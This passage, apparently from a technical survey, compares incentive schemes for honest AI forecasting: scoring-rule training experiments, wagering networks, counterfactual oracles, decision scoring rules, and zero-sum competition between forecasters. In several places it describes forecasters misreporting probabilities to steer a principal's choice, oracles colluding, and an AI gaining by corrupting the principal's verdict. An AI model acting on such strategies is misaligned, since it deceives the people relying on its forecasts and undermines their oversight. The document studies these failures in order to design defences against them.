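| GRPO without division | Subtracts the group average | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| RLOO | Subtracts the average of the other answers | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| PPO | Subtracts a separately learned estimate | 0.5 | 3.8 |

On the simulated questions, standard GRPO pushed every forecast to 1%, the lowest value allowed, when the true probability was below 50%, and to 99%, the highest, when it was above. A developer who checked only whether forecasts fell on the right side of 50% would have missed this, because all four methods did about equally well on that measure (75% on the simulated questions and 67% or 68% on the gene experiments).

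These results closely match the theory about subtraction and division, but they concern honesty about fixed events, since a model's forecast can't change a laboratory result that already exists.

### Five scoring rules on real events

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained forecasters on questions about news events in politics, business, science and sport. They started from GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available language model, and trained it separately with each of five strictly proper scoring rules. For each of 7,076 questions, the model saw only news from before a cutoff date and made eight forecasts, which were all scored against the same recorded outcome. Turtel and colleagues subtracted the group average from each score but left out the division because it would interfere with the scoring rule. They also omitted a common penalty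 for moving away from the original model, since it would trade accuracy for similarity to that model.

Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability p given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and two rules from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%. They tested the models on 965 further questions. The answer was "yes" for 28.5% of them, so always forecasting 28.5% would have given an average Brier penalty of 0.204.

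| Rule used in training | Average Brier penalty | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 11.0 |
| Log | 0.165 | 4.3 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 5.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 4.5 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 9.5 |

All five rules improved the forecasts, and the first four differed little. The table comes from one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times each, the log-trained models did slightly better on average even on the Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The two groups of models differed more consistently in the kinds of error they made. According to a statistical model of the forecasts, training with the Brier score led models to use more of the relevant information, while training with the log score made them less biased and less noisy.

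The poor result for Beta(8,8) fits the earlier worry that exponential rules would make a model careless where they penalize errors lightly, though one run is weak evidence. Beta(8,8) is also uneven, penalizing a small error near 50% almost 1,300 times as heavily as an equal error near 10%. The model trained on it was barely better calibrated than the original model. It also wrote about seven times as much text as the model trained on the spherical score, so the five runs didn't use equal amounts of computing.

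*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a cruder contest, which ranks pairs of a model's own forecasts by their distance from the outcome and trains the model to prefer the closer one. If an event doesn't happen, for example, 5% ranks above 10%. In theory, this winner-take-all contest rewards exaggeration. For an event with a 30% chance, a forecast of 0% beats an honest 30% seven times out of ten. The training still improved the accuracy of two 14-billion-parameter models by 7–10%, so it presumably left the forecasts well short of the extremes that the ranking favours.

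In both studies, the events had already happened when training began, so the models could learn to forecast better but could not learn to make events easier to forecast.

### Models that learn how much to wager

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA, their wagering mechanism, on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and two medical models, Aloe and BioMistral. They kept the models' forecasts fixed and trained only a small network for each model, which took the model's internal state as input and set its wager. Each network learned from its own payouts, without access to the other models' forecasts.

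The table shows how often the combined forecast favoured the right answer. The last column is for a method that learns the weights centrally, with access to all the models' internal states.

| Test | Equal weights | WALLA I | Central weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of Aloe, one with a relevant abstract (PubMedQA) | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Four different models, one with a relevant abstract (PubMedQA) | 76.5% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
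| Same, with an irrelevant abstract for another model | 74.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Four different models, medical exam questions (MedMCQA) | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| Four different models, general knowledge (MMLU) | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| Four different models, science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |

The gain was largest when one copy had the abstract and the others didn't. Aloe alone was right 87.6% of the time with the abstract and 63.1% without it, and the wagers recovered almost all of that difference. On the medical exam questions, the combination beat the best single model, which scored 79.8%. On general knowledge and science, it scored slightly below Gemma 2 alone.

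Luo and colleagues also built a synthetic forecasting test, BayesX, in which the extra evidence often makes an informed forecast less certain. Weighting models by their confidence fails here because it favours the uninformed ones. With four copies of Gemma 2, one informed, the combined forecast under WALLA I was 8.7 percentage points from the correct probabilities, compared with 33 points under equal weights. With twelve copies, the error under WALLA I rose to 24 points because the small wagers of the eleven uninformed copies added up. The error under equal weights was 41 points.

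The networks wagered less well than they could have in theory. On the general knowledge questions, all four models lost on average, although a model can always avoid a loss by wagering nothing. The training target helps explain this. After each question, the network learned from the wager that would have been best in hindsight, which is zero after a defeat and positive after a win. Suppose a model outscores the others by 0.3 half the time and trails them by 0.3 the other half. Its expected advantage is zero, so it should wager nothing, but the network learns the average of its best wagers in hindsight, which is positive. Luo and colleagues note that their target encourages models to keep participating.

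A pilot study by Todasco (2025), *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, found that language models can bet more on the predictions they are more likely to get right, without being trained to. Three models predicted whether six others would answer maths and logic questions correctly, and in half the runs they staked play money on each prediction. Accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be chance. But the models were right on 99% of bets of at least 40,000 coins (168 of 170), compared with 74% of bets of 1,000 coins or less.

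Neither study tests whether competition keeps forecasts honest. WALLA's forecasts couldn't change during training, and in both studies the correct answers existed before anyone placed a bet.

### Predictions that people adapt to

Of all these experiments, only Hudson's let a forecast change what happened. A newer study, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), did so with real people, though without training the AI. It used Newcomb's paradox, a game in which a player takes either one box or two after a predictor has tried to foresee the choice. The AI either always predicted one box or always predicted two, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% as people adapted to its predictions. The rise came from people who faced constant predictions of two boxes, while accuracy stayed about the same for constant predictions of one.

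The AI had learned nothing, but someone looking only at its record would have thought it was improving. This illustrates Hudson's selection route. A developer who tried many fixed policies and kept those whose accuracy rose would favour predictions that people come to fulfil. Subtracting the score of a rival that predicted the same people's choices equally well would remove the advantage of such predictions.

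No published experiment appears to have trained competing language models on events that their forecasts can change. Such an experiment would have to score the models on the same outcome, since scoring them on separate outcomes would still reward them for influencing events.

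## When does another method work better than competition?

Zero-sum scoring needs at least two forecasters who know the same things and don't cooperate. Other methods work with one forecaster, or with several who know different things. But depending on the method, the principal has to leave some forecasts unread, risk taking bad actions, put a value on results, or wait for several outcomes of the same kind.

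### Forecasts that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle, which came up earlier because two of them can collude, earns a score only when a random device erases its answer before anyone sees it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give it the reward

I × S(p, x),

where I is 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. An erased answer can't influence the event, so under any strictly proper rule the oracle does best to report the event's probability given that nobody reads the forecast.

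The counterfactual oracle reports the probability of an event if nobody reads its forecast, not the probability once people read it. It has the same fault as the forecaster in the bank run example, who ignored the forecast's effect on readers and published a figure that was wrong by the time they had read it. However, the oracle has no incentive to favor either 10% or 90%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and the only accurate public forecast for it was 10.5. The network learned only from erased forecasts, which investors never saw. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published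 forecasts did not, because a forecast that is exactly right when investors don't see it is about 23% too low when they do.

For warnings, this inaccuracy is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to be self-defeating. In the stylised epidemic, the oracle would report that many infections are certain if nobody acts on a forecast. Policy makers would then impose distancing and prevent the infections. Hudson's arrangement does worse here because no public forecast would be accurate, and the best one is an uninformative 50%.

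The oracle learns slowly because it learns only from erased answers. If the device erases 1% of answers, ten thousand questions yield about a hundred scores. An automatic system also has to check the erased answers. If the question is whether a treatment works, someone has to try the treatment even though nobody has read the forecast. After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The 2021 design erases answers only in the model of the world that the oracle uses for planning.

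### Taking every action some of the time

A principal who asks for a forecast for each action can't check the forecasts for actions not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, solve this by choosing the action at random and giving the forecaster

S(p_a, x) / π_a,

where a is the action taken, p_a is the forecast for it and π_a is the chance the principal had of taking it. If q_a is the true probability under action a, the expected score is

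Σ π_a × S(p_a, q_a) / π_a = Σ S(p_a, q_a).

The chances cancel, so the forecaster expects the same total score as if the principal had tried every action and scored every forecast, and it gains nothing by steering the principal.

Suppose surgery works 80% of the time and a drug 5%, and the doctor uses the treatment with the better forecast 99% of the time. The forecaster receives the Brier score for the treatment used, divided by the probability that the doctor would use it. An honest forecaster then expects −0.16 from surgery and about −0.05 from the drug, or −0.21 in total. Claiming that surgery never works lowers the total to −0.85. Without the division, the same lie would raise the expected score from −0.16 to about −0.06, because the patient would almost always get the drug, whose outcome is easier to predict.

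Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant might pick any question, and divides the marks for that question by the chance of picking it, students have no reason to neglect any question.

The drawback is that the principal must give every action some chance of being taken. If two forecasters disagree only about an action that the principal will never take, both expect the same score from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, and it can't be honest for both. Even actions that look disastrous need some chance, so a doctor who has heard that a drug kills half the patients must still sometimes prescribe it. If the principal made an exception for such actions, a forecaster could falsely make any action look disastrous, and the lie would never be tested.

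Making the chance tiny doesn't help much. If it is one in a million, the principal tests the action about once in a million decisions and multiplies that one score by a million. Hudson objects that arbitrarily small chances require arbitrarily large amounts of training data, that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action whenever a random draw selects it, and that they may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. Chen and colleagues partly answer the last objection. The principal can read the forecasts first and then choose any probabilities, as long as none is zero.

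But if every possible action is tolerable, randomisation can keep forecasters honest even if they know different things, which zero-sum scoring can't do. In the earlier example, Alice hid action A's 60% chance of success so that the principal would take B, where Bob was further from the truth. If the principal divides their relative scores by π_a, an honest Alice expects 0.01 for A plus 0.1764 for B whichever action the principal favours, and hiding A's chance lowers her expected score by 0.01. Dividing by π_a also removes the problem of choices revealing information. In the example with two medical studies, Alice would report the 35% she believed, since the drug's expected contribution to her score would no longer depend on what Bob recommended.

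### Paying for results

Instead of rewarding accuracy, a principal can give the forecaster a share in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends an action and estimates its value to the principal. One of the simplest rules pays

m·u − m²/2,

where m is the estimate and u is the value of what actually happens. If the recommended action is worth v on average, and v is positive, the expected payment is

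v²/2 − (m − v)²/2.

Like a proper score, this is a reward for the situation minus a penalty for error, but the reward now rises with the action's value instead of its predictability. If a cure is worth 1 and anything else 0, recommending surgery earns 0.32 and recommending the drug earns about 0.001.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe all such rules as ways of selling the expert shares in the principal's project at a rising price. The expert buys until the next share costs more than it is worth, which reveals what the project is worth. Owning shares also gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action.

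The principal learns little from the expert beyond which action to take. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule that reliably produces the best recommendation can reward honesty about only one feature of the outcome, the recommended action's expected value. Suppose one action always yields 5, while another yields 0 or 10.1 with equal probability, an average of 5.05. If the expert receives a tenth of the value minus a Brier penalty for errors in predicting the result, it expects 0.5 from recommending the safe action and 0.505 − 0.25 = 0.255 from recommending the better one, so it recommends the safe action.

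Boeken and colleagues show that the principal can also get an honest forecast by keeping the accuracy bonus small enough. If the principal knows that any two actions differ in expected value by more than some amount Δ, an accuracy bonus that never exceeds Δ can't make a worse action more attractive. In the surgery example the gap is 0.75, so the bonus can be fairly large. When two actions might be almost equally good, the bonus has to be close to zero.

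Paying several experts for results rules out some attractive features of prediction markets. No expert may profit when the project fails, so nobody can bet against it. The principal also can't always pay experts by how much they change the principal's mind. If two pieces of evidence would lead an expert to the same beliefs about the project's value and about what the other experts know, the expert must earn the same for both, even if one would overturn the decision and the other would have no effect.

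### One AI recommends and another forecasts

Oesterheld has suggested a simpler alternative to Hudson's mechanism that also uses two AIs. The first recommends an action, and the second forecasts what will happen if the principal takes it. The principal follows the recommendation, rewards the first AI in proportion to the value of the result, and scores the second with an ordinary proper scoring rule. The first AI has an incentive to get the best result, and the second can't influence the choice because it has already been made. Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper contains a special case in which one expert may know the best action and the other knows what each action would do.

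The two AIs don't need to have the same beliefs. In the example with actions A and B, if Alice recommends and Bob forecasts, she recommends A and he reports 50%. His forecast is ten points too low, but it is honest and the principal takes the right action. An optimistic principal using zero-sum scoring would have taken B.

If they swap roles, Bob recommends B, and Alice warns that it has only a 10% chance. The principal must still take B. If the principal could instead switch to A whenever the forecast for B is below 40%, and then scored Alice's forecast for A, she would again have a reason to mislead. An honest warning would lead to A, where her expected Brier score is −0.24. If she reported 40% for B, the principal would take B and her expected score would be higher, at −0.18.

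Hudson's main objection is that the principal has to specify a utility function, a rule that puts a value on every possible outcome. Anyone who could do that properly could skip the forecasters and train an AI to maximise that function. Oesterheld replies that the principal doesn't need to write the function down, and only has to judge the one outcome that happens and set the reward accordingly. With zero-sum scoring, the principal doesn't have to judge that outcome but has the harder task of comparing whole probability distributions over outcomes and deciding which is best. An AI might also learn to make a distribution look better than it is.

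Hudson thinks people are safer choosing an action after seeing the forecasts than letting a utility function choose for them. But a decision scoring rule also allows this, since the principal can ask for forecasts for every action, choose an action, and reward the forecaster based on the result. Hudson makes a stronger objection in the paper, which is that an outcome can change what the principal values or whether the principal can report it honestly. An AI rewarded according to the principal's verdict gains from any action that corrupts the verdict. In zero-sum competition, two equally informed forecasters would both predict the corrupted verdict, and neither would gain from it.

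So the split between recommender and forecaster looks better when results are easy to judge, such as whether a patient recovered, and competition looks better when an AI's advice could affect the judge. Competition also works for a wider range of preferences. Chen and colleagues prove that a principal can reward a single expert for recommending the best action only if some convex function ranks gambles as the principal does. This condition holds for anyone who maximises expected value, but not for a hospital that would rather toss a coin for its only donor kidney than give it to either of two patients outright, because a convex function can't rank a mixture above both of its components. Hudson's result for optimistic principals requires only consistent preferences, which the hospital has.

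### Scoring against the truth itself

In an earlier example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster gained by misreporting the chances of the action that the principal took. Their impossibility theorem shows more generally that, for any of the usual strictly proper rules, there is some way of reacting to forecasts that lets a forecaster gain from such a lie, even if forecasts affect the outcome only through the action taken.

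Choosing an action at random doesn't prevent this unless the principal also divides the score by the probability of choosing that action. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of success and a second is sure to fail. The principal takes the first action three quarters of the time if the forecasts are honest, but takes the second three quarters of the time if the forecaster gives the second a 10% chance of success. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.1875, while one who reports the false 10% expects a better score of −0.07.

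Their remedy for people who can't put a value on outcomes is the method mentioned earlier, which replaces the score with an estimate of the divergence D from several outcomes. Suppose a newspaper publishes one forecast p for two similar banks, and the outcomes x₁ and x₂ are independent events with the same true chance q. The penalty is

(x₁ − p)(x₂ − p).

Each factor is q − p on average, so the product of the two independent factors averages (q − p)², which is D. A forecaster who correctly says 70% has a penalty of 0.09 if both banks suffer runs, 0.49 if neither does and −0.21 if only one does. The expected penalty is zero, as it would be for a correct forecast of 10% or 50%, so the forecaster gains nothing from more predictable banks.

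For n outcomes under the same action, the estimator is

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1),

where p̂ is the share of cases in which the event happened. The second term, which corrects for chance, would divide by zero with one outcome, so the principal needs at least two for each action taken. Boeken and colleagues give a similar estimator for outcomes that are numbers, such as temperatures.

This is a relative score against a rival who reports the true probability. The average squared gap for the two banks is ½(x₁ − p)² + ½(x₂ − p)². Subtracting ½(x₁ − x₂)² leaves the product above. The subtracted amount averages q(1 − q), which is the penalty such a rival would expect. In Hudson's arrangement with one published forecast, a second forecaster has to work out the true probability. Here the difference between the two outcomes replaces the second forecaster, so there is nobody to collude with, and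 no forecaster can know more than the implied rival.

The outcomes do have to be independent. If a financial crisis decides the fate of both banks, x₁ always equals x₂ and the penalty is (x₁ − p)², the ordinary Brier penalty. With a correlation of ρ between the outcomes, the expected penalty is

(q − p)² + ρq(1 − q),

so a fraction ρ of the reward for predictability comes back. With a correlation of 0.2, the best report in the earlier 60% example is about 61.3%, compared with 67.5% under the absolute Brier score.

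The estimate is also noisy. If the true chance is 50%, a correct forecast for two banks has a penalty of 0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability, while an error of five percentage points adds only 0.0025 on average. Detecting that error would take thousands of pairs. When one forecast covers a hundred banks, the typical noise in a correct forecast's penalty falls to about 0.004.

Unlike asking for a forecast for each action, this method works even when people react directly to the forecast, if an accurate forecast exists. But it gives the forecaster no reason to be honest about actions the principal doesn't take. In Othman and Sandholm's example, a forecaster who understates surgery's chances so that the patient gets the drug expects zero penalty, the same as an honest forecaster. In zero-sum competition, a rival would gain by correcting the lie.

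### Training that ignores influence

A developer can also keep the same scoring rule and change what training holds fixed. A forecast p is performatively stable if it is the best forecast for the outcomes it produced, treating those outcomes as given. Under a strictly proper rule, this means p equals f(p), the outcome distribution that p produces, so the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points of f.

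The simplest way to reach one is to retrain repeatedly. The developer publishes a forecast, records what happens, fits the next forecast to those records and publishes that, so that each forecast is

p_next = f(p).

In the 60% example, an opening forecast of 90% is followed by forecasts of 69%, 62.7%, 60.8% and 60.2%. Each round removes 70% of the remaining error because the influence is 0.3. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that small gradient steps can reach a fixed point if each step treats the latest outcomes as given.

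In the bank run example, the starting point alone determines whether retraining ends at 10% or 90%. That removes the incentive to choose one over the other, but the result may still be bad. Retraining may also never settle. In the epidemic example, a forecast of certain infections leads people to distance, which prevents the outbreak. The next forecast is therefore no outbreak, so people stop distancing, and the forecast after that returns to certain infections.

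Separate forecasts for each action avoid both problems if forecasts affect results only through the action taken. The chance that surgery works then doesn't depend on the forecast, so a model with enough data gets it right after one round, and retraining changes nothing. Boeken and colleagues prove this under certain conditions. Every action must have some chance of being taken, because doctors who never operate produce no data about surgery. Also, nothing hidden can affect both the choice and the result, as would happen if doctors operated only on the healthiest patients and the data didn't record patients' health.

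If training ignores influence, competition may add little, as Hudson found with exact copies in the toy world. Competition matters more when search or selection favours high scores, because a fixed training target then doesn't remove the reward for influence.

### The methods compared

The table lists what each method assumes and what it guarantees if the assumptions hold. The last two rows cover methods from earlier sections, the exponential rules and the zero-sum mechanism for choosing actions.

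| Method | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Some answers go unread, a system can check them automatically, and oracles don't help each other | An honest forecast of what happens if nobody reads it |
| Random choice, with scores divided by the chances | The principal gives every action a known chance above zero | Honest forecasts for every action, even from forecasters who know different things |
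| Decision scoring rule | The principal can value the outcome that occurs | The action the expert thinks best, and its expected value |
| Results plus a small accuracy bonus | As above, with a known minimum gap between actions | The best action and an honest forecast for it |
| Separate recommender and forecaster | The principal can value the outcome and always follows the recommendation | The action the recommender thinks best, and the forecaster's honest forecast for it |
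| Estimated divergence | At least two independent outcomes for each forecast and action taken, and an accurate forecast exists | An accurate forecast for the actions taken, with no reward for predictability |
| Performatively stable training | Retraining settles down, and the model doesn't seek influence | A fixed point that depends on where training started |
| Exponential scoring rule | Two outcomes and a known limit on influence | A nearly accurate forecast, but a preference for one outcome |
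| Zero-sum scoring with an optimistic principal | Forecasters know the same things and don't cooperate, and forecasts matter only through the action | The best action and an honest forecast for it, without putting a value on outcomes |
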